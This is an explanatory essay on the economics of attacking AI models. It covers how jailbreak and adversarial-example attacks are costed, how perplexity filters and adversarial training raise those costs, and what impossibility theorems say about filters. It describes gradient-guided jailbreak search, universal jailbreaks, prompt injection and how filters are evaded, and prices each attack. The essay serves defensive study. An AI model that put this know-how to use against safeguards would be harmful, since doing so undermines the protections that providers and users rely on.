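# The Security Value of Making Attacks on AI Models Expensive

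## What makes an attack on a model expensive?

Attackers look for inputs that make AI models fail at tasks such as sorting images, flagging malicious files and refusing dangerous requests. With enough computing power, attempts or skilled labour, they can break most models in use. Much recent research therefore examines how expensive a successful attack is, and whether making it expensive enough protects anyone. Researchers disagree about whether a more expensive attack means a more secure model, and arguing either side requires a way to state how expensive an attack is.

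### Attacks and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce an erroneous output. The classic example is a photograph altered with a faint pattern so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still recognises it. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. The US standards agency NIST's terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), classes jailbreaks as attacks by the system's own user and distinguishes them from instructions that a third party plants in a document the model will read.

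A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can test a claim of security without one, because no experiment could contradict it. Limits on spending were a later addition. Research on images usually limited how much the attacker could change each pixel, so that the picture still looked normal. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this limit makes little sense for a chatbot, since no human inspects the prompt and the attacker has no reason to keep it inconspicuous. They proposed limiting the number of times the attacker can run the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also counts among the attacker's capabilities computational effort and the complexity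 of the machinery the attack needs.

Access matters as much as budget. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute anything from them. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Many real cases, called gray-box, fall in between, such as when the attacker has a model's weights but not those of the filter in front of it. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the most efficient white-box attack never needs more computing than the most efficient black-box one. Jain and colleagues point out that someone who has a language model's weights can often retrain it to remove the safeguards, and then doesn't need a clever prompt.

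### What an attacker can spend

Five kinds of cost turn up in the literature, and most studies report only one or two of them.

- Compute: the arithmetic an attack uses, on the target and on any helper models.
- Queries: the inputs the attacker sends to the target. The query budget is the number the attacker can send before something stops them.
- Money: fees for access, rented hardware, wages, extra accounts.
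- Expert time: the hours of people who know how to devise an attack, adapt it and judge whether the answer it produced is any good.
- Exposure: the chance of detection, and whatever the attacker loses if it happens.

Compute has had the most exact treatment, largely because of a contrast between pictures and text.

### Pixels and words

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, and an attacker can raise or lower each one by an arbitrarily small amount. Someone with the model's weights can compute the gradient, which gives how the model's error would change if each number rose slightly. In the simplest attack that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes, the attacker computes the gradient once, uses it to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and then changes all the pixels at once.

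*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this method and explained why so little computation can cause so many errors. If a unit in a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then moving every input by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a change of 0.007 in each, too small to see, shifts the sum by about a thousand times m. On handwritten digits, with a larger and visible change, one step raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

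An attacker cannot follow the gradient directly when changing text, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between one token and the next. The gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, which the attacker cannot make, so it gives only a rough hint about which swaps might help. The attacker has to test the candidates by running the model on each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token string allows about a million single-token swaps, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of that length.

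For a while, the difficulty of searching through text was enough to defeat automated attacks. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two of the best text attacks of the day, letting each alter up to 30 tokens. In the setting most favourable to it, the stronger attack drew toxic output 84% of the time from GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, but only 8% of the time from Vicuna, which had some. The attacks also failed on test cases where brute-force search had shown that a working input existed. The paper's attacks on models that accept images as well as text succeeded easily by altering the image. The models were still easy to break, and the text attacks had failed because their search was too weak.

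Better searches arrived the same year. Jain and colleagues put the budget of the best known one, by Zou and colleagues, at 513,000 model evaluations, or 500 steps against two models with 513 evaluations per model per step. An attack on an image classifier needs one to five gradient computations. They call the gap five to six orders of magnitude, but say the weakness of text search "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." The gap applies only to automated search. People have been persuading chatbots to break their rules in ordinary sentences since the first ones appeared, without computing gradients.

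### Counting the operations

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the rule that most of the field uses to count compute. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication. As a token passes through the model, each parameter (each weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, in which the model reads a text and produces its prediction, therefore costs about

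2 × parameters × tokens.

A backward pass, which computes gradients, costs about twice as much again. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weights coding model, gives the reason: the computation has to find gradients both for the weights and for the inputs to each layer. Training needs a forward and a backward pass and so costs about 6 operations per parameter per token. (An attacker who is changing the prompt and leaving the weights alone needs only the input gradients, so for attacks the rule overcounts a little.)

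The rule leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, dividing the number of tokens by 12 times the model's width gives this extra compute as a fraction of the compute the rule counts. For a model with a width of 4,096, the extra is about 0.2% at 100 tokens, but at 49,000 tokens it doubles the total. The rule therefore works for short prompts but not for very long ones.

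In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to an attack that uses the kind of search Zou and colleagues devised, with 128 candidates at each step. Suppose the target has 7 billion parameters and the prompt is 100 tokens long.

- One forward pass: 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 trillion operations.
- One gradient, which Ehghaghi and colleagues charge at three forward passes to cover some overhead: 4.2 trillion.
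- Testing 128 candidates: 128 × 1.4 trillion, or about 179 trillion.
- One step of the search: about 183 trillion.

Testing candidates takes nearly 98% of the compute, so the exact estimate for the gradient hardly matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that counting the gradient as two or four forward passes changed the compute per step by about 1% for large models. An attacker who could follow the gradient directly, as with an image, would use 4.2 trillion operations per step and might need only one step.

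At the same prompt length and model size, the 513,000 evaluations in the budget that Jain and colleagues quote take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is enough to train the same model on about 17 million tokens, whereas developers train models of this size on trillions.

### Why the costs do not convert

The number of operations an attack requires is a convenient but imprecise measure of its expense. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that energy, GPU-hours and dollars all follow from this FLOP count, multiplied by a factor for the hardware or the contract. But by their own account, the choice of chip, software and batching can change running time by orders of magnitude, and the count ignores memory bandwidth and how far the work can run in parallel. In their experiments, a ten-step search on each of 200 harmful requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single L40S, a data-centre GPU, or about one to three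 minutes per request. If such a chip rents for a dollar an hour (a round figure for illustration), each request costs at most five cents.

Compute is an even less reliable substitute for queries. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the attacker pays a fee and uses up part of the query budget with each query, and more hardware will not reopen a blocked account. An attacker can partly get around this by developing the attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this approach using a model of half a billion parameters for practice and one of 8 billion in place of the closed system. The attack worked on 15% of requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so extra compute could replace access only up to a point. They stopped at ten steps, and a longer search or a closer substitute might do better.

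Expert time is different again, because an attacker doesn't have to spend it anew on every attack. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, the gradient-guided search had used an average of about 400 trillion operations per request by the time half the requests had succeeded. Ready-made prompt templates reached the same point at about 23 trillion. The second figure excludes the hours people spent devising the templates, because later attackers could use them without repeating that work. Reuse goes furthest with a universal jailbreak, which works across most requests in a harmful domain. Its finder does the work once, and the average time spent per request falls with every use. The same attack may therefore take its inventor weeks and a copyist a few seconds.

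Exposure has no natural unit. The same log entry could lose a student a free account or reveal an intelligence service's operation, and those are very different losses. Exposure also depends on how the attacker reaches the model. Someone who holds the weights can try a million prompts unobserved on a private machine, while a million prompts to a hosted model leave a million records for the provider to search. Two attacks that use the same number of FLOPs can therefore carry very different risks for the attacker, and a threat model that specifies only one kind of budget will miss the difference.

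### The work factor

Computer security had a term for the resources needed to get around a safeguard, the "work factor", long before anyone attacked a neural network. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder adopted the principle, from analysts of physical security, that a designer should compare the work factor with the resources of a potential attacker.

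Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. If an attacker has to type each one at a terminal, at ten seconds a try, guessing it could take up to 53 days of nonstop typing, and the password may be adequate. An attacker with a computer that tries a million passwords a second needs less than half a second. The password and the number of possible guesses are the same in both cases, so the work factor has to be compared with a particular attacker's resources to judge whether the password is safe.

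Cryptography relies on this comparison. An attacker can in principle break any ordinary cipher by trying every key, so cryptographers call a cipher secure when the best known attack is infeasible. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the legitimate user. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to apply the same standard to language models, asking whether a jailbreak is feasible on a realistic budget and not merely whether one exists.

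Saltzer and Schroeder paired the work factor with a second idea from physical security, compromise recording, which bears on the attacker's risk of exposure. If a flimsy filing cabinet has an unbreakable padlock, a thief can still get in by breaking the cabinet, but the owner will see the damage. They doubted the idea would be useful in computers, where a clever intruder could undo the damage and alter the records. It suits a hosted AI model better than the shared computers of 1975, because the provider keeps the log where a user who can only send prompts can't reach it.

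They had doubts about the work factor too. One can calculate it for a password because the attack consists of trying every password. Many other mechanisms fall to indirect strategies, such as searching for a programming error, and reliable estimates of how long such a search will take "are very difficult to make." Language models mostly present the same difficulty. The 7 × 10¹⁷ operations above are what one search method needs at its 2023 settings, and someone with the right paragraph of plain English may need only one query. A cipher's work factor also assumes that nobody has a shortcut, but cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts in the standard ciphers, whereas the text attacks that failed against Vicuna in 2023 were superseded within the year.

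## Does raising the attacker's cost count as security?

Saltzer and Schroeder's test compares the work an attack takes with the resources the attacker has. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner declined to apply it to machine learning, writing that it is "not meaningful" to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand optimisation steps. Suppose two image classifiers resist the same share of attacks, but finding a working input takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other. In their view, the slower one is no more robust. Five years later, Jain and colleagues took nearly the opposite position for language models, proposing the attacker's computing budget as the main limit in a threat model.

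### The 2018 objection

The objection is partly about definitions. Researchers working on image classifiers usually measured robustness as the share of pictures a model still labels correctly when the attacker may make any change up to a set size. Slowing the attacker's search doesn't change that share, because the bad inputs still exist. A 2019 guide to testing defences by Carlini and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2018 paper, gave three reasons for studying such inputs, and only one involves a real attacker. Another is to learn the worst a system could do by chance. A fault that occurs once in a billion cases has just under a 0.1% chance of turning up in a million random tests, so researchers search for it deliberately, and it counts as a fault however long the search takes. The third is to measure how far machine perception falls short of human perception. An attacker's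 budget is irrelevant to both of these aims.

A limit on an attacker's computation could matter to someone who wants to stop real attackers, but Carlini and colleagues told testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary. They argued that few reasonable threat models let an attacker compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. On standard image benchmarks, attacks with full access to the model generally converge within 1,000 steps, though in some cases researchers have needed a million.

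The 2018 paper also gives evidence on whether claims that an attack takes too much computation are reliable. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker who followed it. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. For two of the defences, the inventors had considered a stronger attack but set it aside, at least partly because of the computation it would take.

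One of the two defences, by Xie and colleagues, resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allowed about 12,500 combinations. Their own best attack, which covered a small set of combinations, left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged over a random sample of combinations at each step, and accuracy fell to zero. The other defence, PixelDefend, used a second neural network to clean each picture before classifying it. Its inventors reported 46% accuracy under attack and doubted that anyone could attack the whole pipeline, because calculating gradients through the cleaning step took so much computation and was so unreliable. Athalye and colleagues replaced that calculation with a fast approximation and reduced accuracy to 9%.

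Both sets of inventors had estimated the effort required for the obvious attack, but an easier one existed. This is a stronger argument than the one about seconds. The best known attack shows the most effort an attacker would need, and only a proof could establish the minimum. Jain and colleagues recognised this gap and listed as an open question whether anyone could certify a minimum computing budget for breaking a given defence.

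### Compute as the limit on text attacks

They reopened the matter because the costs of attacking text and attacking images differ by five to six orders of magnitude. They argued that real attackers have to take costs on that scale into account, so a defence that multiplies them is worth having. They also made the practical point that nobody can simulate an attacker with unlimited resources. They thought academics had spent too long on attackers with full access. Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploads against copyrighted material, get much of their security from keeping their models' parameters secret.

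The defence that best supported their case was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and its logarithm is the average negative log probability of the text's tokens. Automated search tends to produce gibberish, which has high perplexity. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that the filter would react to the attack string and not to the topic. They also tried a windowed version, which checks the prompt ten tokens at a time.

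Without a filter, the attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% of the time on Guanaco, two open 7-billion-parameter models. The windowed filter caught every attack string on all five models tested, and the plain filter let through at most 1%. Jain and colleagues then added low perplexity as a second goal for the attack's search, but the search performed poorly with both goals. At the heaviest weighting of perplexity that still left the attack somewhat effective, about a fifth of the 20-token strings and about a third of the 10-token strings got past the windowed filter.

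The filter also blocked harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the plain version flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed version 8.9%, with a range from 2.5% on one model to 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues rounded this to one in ten and called dropping that many prompts untenable. They suggested passing flagged prompts to a further check, or using the flags to help find malicious users.

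### What the budget costs in dollars

Jain and colleagues gave no price for the attack, but one can be estimated from their figures. Their budget of 513,000 evaluations comes to about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. A data-centre GPU that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 7,200 seconds, or two hours. If the GPU rents for two dollars an hour (a round figure for illustration), the attack costs about four dollars.

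An image attack that is five or six orders of magnitude cheaper than a $4 text attack costs between 0.0004 and 0.004 cents, but anyone with four dollars can afford either. The $4 estimate may well be low, because real searches use hardware inefficiently, and Jain and colleagues mention that finding one string can take hours on several GPUs. Eight GPUs running for eight hours would cost $128 at the same rate, which might deter a casual attacker but is unlikely to deter a criminal group.

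The expense is a problem for people who have to run the attack thousands of times. In adversarial training, a developer teaches a model to resist attacks by generating fresh ones throughout training. Ten thousand attacks at two hours each would take 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000, and the developer would have to repeat the work as the model changed. Jain and colleagues judged this infeasible and trained on human-written prompts instead, which barely affected the attack. Outside testers face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* notes that independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences in earlier work, and predicts fewer such checks on language models because each one costs much more. A defence that makes attacks slow can therefore keep its good reputation just because few people can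 afford to test it.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) ran a second test of the perplexity filter in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, attacking it with a newer search method that they had adapted to the filter. (Jonas Geiping is an author of both papers.) They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 50 harmful requests, and set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary prompts would pass. They also built a filter that scores text from a table of how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur, which takes almost no compute to run. The last two columns below are calculated from their operation counts, using the GPU speed and rent assumed above.

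| Filter | Attack success | Median operations | GPU time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6 minutes | $0.19 |
| Table of token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes | $0.29 |
| Model's own perplexity, windowed | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes | $1.30 |

Either filter cut the attack's success rate by 28 percentage points, which is worth having. The 2023 filter also made the search about seven times as expensive as with no filter, and four and a half times as expensive as with the table filter. Boreiko and colleagues call this extra expense "obfuscated security" and regard it as a drawback, because testers with fixed budgets can miss weaknesses. At about a dollar, it also seems unlikely to protect anyone from a determined attacker. A stricter threshold was more effective. When they set the table filter to block 5% of ordinary text, the attack struggled to succeed more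 than a quarter of the time.

### Constant factors and key length

Ciphers are accepted as secure because breaking them takes too much computation, so increasing the effort an attack requires must count as security in some circumstances. A good cipher differs from the perplexity filter in how that effort grows.

The filter multiplies the attacker's work by a constant. A $4 attack becomes a $28 attack, but once someone finds a search that is seven times more efficient, it costs $4 again and the defender needs a new idea. A defence could instead have a setting n, like the length of a cryptographic key, that doubles the attacker's work each time it increases by one. The attack would then cost 4 × 2ⁿ dollars, or about $4.3 billion at n = 30. If attackers became a thousand times more efficient, the defender could bring the cost back to about where it was by raising n by ten.

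The doubling depends on the attacker learning nothing from a near miss. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong by one bit produces nonsense that gives no clue about which bit to change, so the attacker has to go on guessing. An image or prompt that almost works usually does give a clue, such as a gradient or a slightly higher chance of the wanted answer. The 12,500 combinations in Xie and colleagues' defence offered so little protection because the attacker could learn from a handful what would work on nearly all. Carlini and colleagues warn that an exponentially large set of random choices may not make the attack exponentially harder.

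The most obvious way for developers of language models to increase the compute an attack needs is to make the model larger. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared models of half a billion and 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family. The compute that the gradient-guided search needed to reach 50% success rose twentyfold. But most of that increase comes from running a model fourteen times the size, which also raises the compute the developer needs for every query. For attacks using ready-made templates, the compute less than tripled.

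Developers who can afford adversarial training can also use it to make attacks more expensive. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of up to 11.6 billion parameters against an automated text attack. Five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. They also measured how much compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate on a spam filter as the developer trained for longer. At every model size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the attacker's compute grew as a power of the training compute, with an exponent below one, rather than exponentially. If the exponent were a half (a value picked for illustration), the developer would have to use 10,000 times as much compute to make the attacker use 100 times as much. The developer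 does have two advantages. Training is done once, while the attacker needs compute for each new input. Larger models also started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, attack will eventually take more compute than defence.

The most promising setting may be how long a model reasons before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) increased this time for two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite an injected message meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to look something up on a web page where someone had planted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, even when the attacker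 used longer prompts or made more attempts.

Longer reasoning did not work where the rules were vague. With requests for harmful help, attackers kept finding wordings that the policy did not clearly forbid, and more reasoning could not settle what the policy had left open. Zaremba and colleagues also describe an attack that aims to make the model think less, which would undo the defender's increase in reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning does more for models that are already robust, so a developer can't use it to replace earlier work on robustness. All these experiments measure how particular attacks fared. They don't establish a minimum cost for the best attack, which the comparison with cryptography would require.

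### When a price protects

A defence without exponential growth can still be worth having, if the price it sets is high enough for the attackers it faces. Let C be what an attacker expects to spend on a given route before something works, n the number of times the attacker can then use the result, and G what each use is worth to that attacker. Cost keeps the attacker away if

C > n × G

on every route available. An attacker with more motive than money gives up sooner, when the budget runs out, so willingness to pay is at most the smaller of n × G and what the attacker has. From this, and from the defender's own bills, five conditions follow.

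1. The cheapest route has to be expensive. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one way in, and the defender has to show that there is none. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model before and after extra safety training. For a rewriting attack, in which another language model rewords the request, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose from 31 to 45 trillion operations. For templates it rose only from 21 to 25 trillion, and an attacker who can choose will pay the 25. The same model was about five times as expensive to break on harassment as on cybercrime, so an average over topics can mislead as well. Training against one kind of attack may also leave another untouched: Howe and colleagues' models learned to resist attack text at the end of a prompt, and none reliably resisted it at the beginning. People who write jailbreaks by hand are a route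 of their own, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* reports that they still outperformed automated attacks in 2025.

2. The attacker must not be able to reuse the result. Someone who recovers one person's encryption key can read one person's messages. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak has no such limit. If a string that cost four dollars to find works on a thousand requests, each costs 0.4 cents, and even a hundredfold slowdown raises that only to 40 cents.

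3. The price has to last as long as the need for protection. Better search methods and cheaper hardware bring it down, and so, at times, does the developer. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed one open model, Tulu 3, through its successive stages of training. After the first stage of instruction training, templates needed 52 trillion operations to reach 50% success. After two further stages, which its developers had added to improve the model, they needed 26 trillion.

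4. The attacker's gain has to be smaller than the price. Here the two sides of the dispute can both be right. One second on the GPU above costs about 0.06 cents and ten seconds about 0.6 cents, so the slower classifier in the 2018 example deters nobody. The same tenfold increase from four dollars to $40 would stop someone who stood to gain $20. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the ratio to argue for counting cost. They imagine one model that writes a defamatory article at once and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth, and they object that the usual success rate scores the two alike. The difference is real, though it protects the victim only if the person asking gives up before the tenth try. They leave it to future work to weigh what a jailbreak is worth to the attacker against what it costs.

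5. The defence has to cost the defender less than it costs the attacker. Attackers pay only when they attack, whereas a filter runs on everybody's prompts and longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Jain and colleagues also tried having another model paraphrase each prompt first. Attack success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, but the quality of ordinary answers dropped by roughly 10%, for all users. Even the well-tuned perplexity filter in Boreiko and colleagues' test blocks one ordinary prompt in a thousand. If a service receives one attack for every million ordinary prompts, that filter turns away a thousand legitimate prompts and, apart from making the attack less likely to work, adds $1.11 to one attacker's bill.

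## What do the impossibility theorems say about attackers with limited computing power?

The attack costs given so far come from attacks that people have tried, and a better attack could lower any of them. Theorists look for results that cover every attack, or every defence, of a given kind. In most of their papers, a model counts as vulnerable if any harmful input exists. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find that input by trying every possible one, but a real attacker may never find it.

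Theorists usually model a more realistic attacker as one who runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds any such power. The theorems below differ in whose computing power they limit, and it isn't always the attacker's.

### A limit on the developer

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why attackers could fool every known image classifier. They listed four possible reasons:

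1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but the computation is infeasible.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They gave evidence against the second reason and proved that the third is possible. For the second, suppose a developer has a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. The developer can test them all on the same examples and keep the best. Each time the list doubles, the developer needs only a fixed number of additional examples but has to do twice as much testing. A list of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates might need only a modest data set, yet testing them all would take about 10³⁰ rounds.

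For the third reason, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task of sorting points in a high-dimensional space into two groups. A developer can quickly learn a simple linear rule that sorts ordinary points well. A robust rule also exists, but it depends on a few randomly chosen directions, along which both groups closely resemble noise. They considered algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, which include the gradient-based methods used to train neural networks. To learn the robust rule, any such algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) dropped the restriction to averages and proved a similar result from a standard cryptographic assumption.

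Here the shortage of computing power hurts the defender. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) similarly implies that defending a model during training can be strictly harder than attacking it. Nobody knows whether photographs resemble the constructed task. Bubeck and colleagues note that people seem to classify images robustly, which suggests that a robust classifier exists, but not that finding one is infeasible. Their theorem also doesn't establish how much computing power an attacker needs, so a developer who can't find a robust classifier might still end up with a classifier that takes a lot of computing power to break.

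### A limit on the attacker

Computational difficulty can also help the defender. A year after Athalye and colleagues rejected limits on an attacker's computing power, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a task in which the defense works only if the attacker's computing power is limited.

One construction starts with any classifier that does well on ordinary inputs and badly on slightly altered ones, and attaches a digital signature to each input. A signature is a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The new classifier checks the signature first and refuses to answer if it doesn't match, so an attacker who alters the input needs a new signature for the altered version. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find one by trying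 every possible signature, but a polynomial-time attacker can't unless the signature scheme is breakable.

The classifier also needs the public key, so Garg and colleagues put a fresh one inside each input. An attacker could then substitute a different key and sign with that. To prevent this, they store the key in an error-correcting code, which still decodes correctly after many of its bits have changed. Replacing the key would then take more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

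Against a polynomial-time attacker, the finished classifier makes almost no more errors than on ordinary inputs. An unlimited attacker succeeds about as often as against the original classifier and only has to change a few more bits, which hold the signature. Garg and colleagues also built a version that must always answer. Its error rate is close to zero against the polynomial-time attacker and about one half, the same as random guessing, against the unlimited one.

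This is the protection that a good cipher gives, because harmful inputs exist but finding them takes more computing power than any attacker has. It answers the 2018 objection in principle, but few real systems could use it. A signature shows that nobody has changed an input since a trusted party signed it. A camera could perhaps sign its photographs, but a chatbot's user writes the prompt, so there is no trusted original to protect. Garg and colleagues claim only that such a task exists, and they leave image classification as an open question. They also note a case where computational difficulty can't help, since Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had proved that when the parts of an input vary independently, a polynomial-time attacker can find a harmful input by changing a small share of them.

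Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, that any such gap between limited and unlimited attackers requires problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, even in typical cases. Cryptography also depends on such problems existing, which nobody has proved.

### A limit on nobody

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, limit neither side's computing power. They ask how long a prompt has to be to bring out a behaviour that training has made rare. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, an ill-behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the rest. The two have to differ by at least a fixed amount β per sentence, however long the text gets, and the ill-behaved writer has to stay ill-behaved after any prompt. Some prompt of the following length, in sentences, then makes the model behave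 almost as badly as the ill-behaved writer:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4),

where ε is how far short of that the model may fall.

Most of the formula follows from updating odds. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved writer multiplies the odds that this writer is at work by about e^β. The odds start near α, so they become even after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Llama models that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With these values, the behaviour has a starting probability between one in 10 trillion and one in 66 million, and one to six sentences bring the odds to even. In a test on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it took about three sentences.

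By these numbers, a defender gains little from making the behaviour rarer. Making it a thousand times rarer adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the bracket, which lengthens the prompt by between a third of a sentence and a sentence and a half. Generating a thousand answers and sending only the best-behaved one lengthens it by the same amount, and the developer pays for all thousand. Lengthening a cipher's key, by contrast, adds little work for the defender and a great deal for the attacker. Fixed instructions placed ahead of the user's prompt help more, because the prompt length in the theorem grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a cap on prompt length could protect a model in theory. However, their formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, and a shorter prompt might also work.

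The length of a prompt doesn't measure how hard it is to find. The proof takes the prompt's sentences from the model's ill-behaved component, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in for it and got results close to their predictions, so the search seems to take little effort for the behaviours they tested. Those were traits such as disagreeableness, which are very different from expert help with a weapon. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes, so it doesn't guarantee that an attacker who needs twenty correct steps will get them.

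### A limit on the filter

Many developers put a small, fast filter in front of a large model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied whether such a filter can be reliable. They make four assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Its maker can send the model prompts but can't see the weights.
- It has to let ordinary prompts through, and these vary a great deal.
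- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open, however many machines work on them at once.

Under these assumptions, for some model there is a source of harmful prompts that no filter of this kind can tell from innocent ones. The attacker needs hardly more computing power than someone writing innocent prompts. The result depends on the gap in computing power between the filter and the model, so a defender who has more resources but puts them all into the model widens that gap.

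The theorem concerns a model built for the proof, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived, so it is narrower than the limit on every filter described in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). In the later version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside filter has to work whatever model is behind it, so one counterexample is enough. That is a fair answer to a regulator who wants one filter for all models, but a weaker one to a company that filters its own model and can inspect the weights. Their conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability also goes beyond the theorem, since a filter that fails on specially constructed prompts may still stop most attackers.

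How many filters the theorem covers depends on the meaning of "significantly". If a puzzle takes t steps to open, the assumption typically guarantees only that filters running for fewer than about t^c steps can't open it, for some c between 0 and 1. For a model that can spend a trillion steps, a c of 0.9 means the theorem covers filters that run for up to about a sixteenth as many steps, which would include many in use. If c is 0.5, it covers only filters that run for up to about a millionth as many.

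*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) sets explicit limits on both sides' computing power. It shows that for any classification task a developer can feasibly learn, there is either an attack that beats every much weaker defender or a defence that withstands every much weaker attacker. "Much weaker" means having less than about the square root of the stronger side's computing power. The four-dollar text attack priced earlier used about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, whose square root is about 800 million. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on a single token takes 14 billion operations. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem would therefore cover that attacker only against defenders without enough computing power to run the model.

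They also proved that computing after the input arrives can help a defender. On a task they constructed, a defence that does this withstands attackers whose budgets are comparable to its own training budget, while any fixed model with the same training budget fails against far weaker attackers. This gives some theoretical support to the experiments by Zaremba and colleagues on longer reasoning, but only loosely, because the defence in the proof runs a separate computation and doesn't use the trained model.

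### From growth rates to prices

"Polynomial time" describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, while the price of an attack depends on the work at one size. An attack that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial, but at n = 1,000 it takes 10³⁰ steps, which would cost about $5.6 trillion at the GPU speed and rent assumed earlier. An attack that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential, but at the same size it takes 1,024 steps and costs almost nothing. Theorists distinguish polynomial from exponential time because the distinction holds on any ordinary computer and because the exponential attack always becomes harder once n is large enough. A deployed model has a fixed size, which may be too small for the exponential attack to be the harder one.

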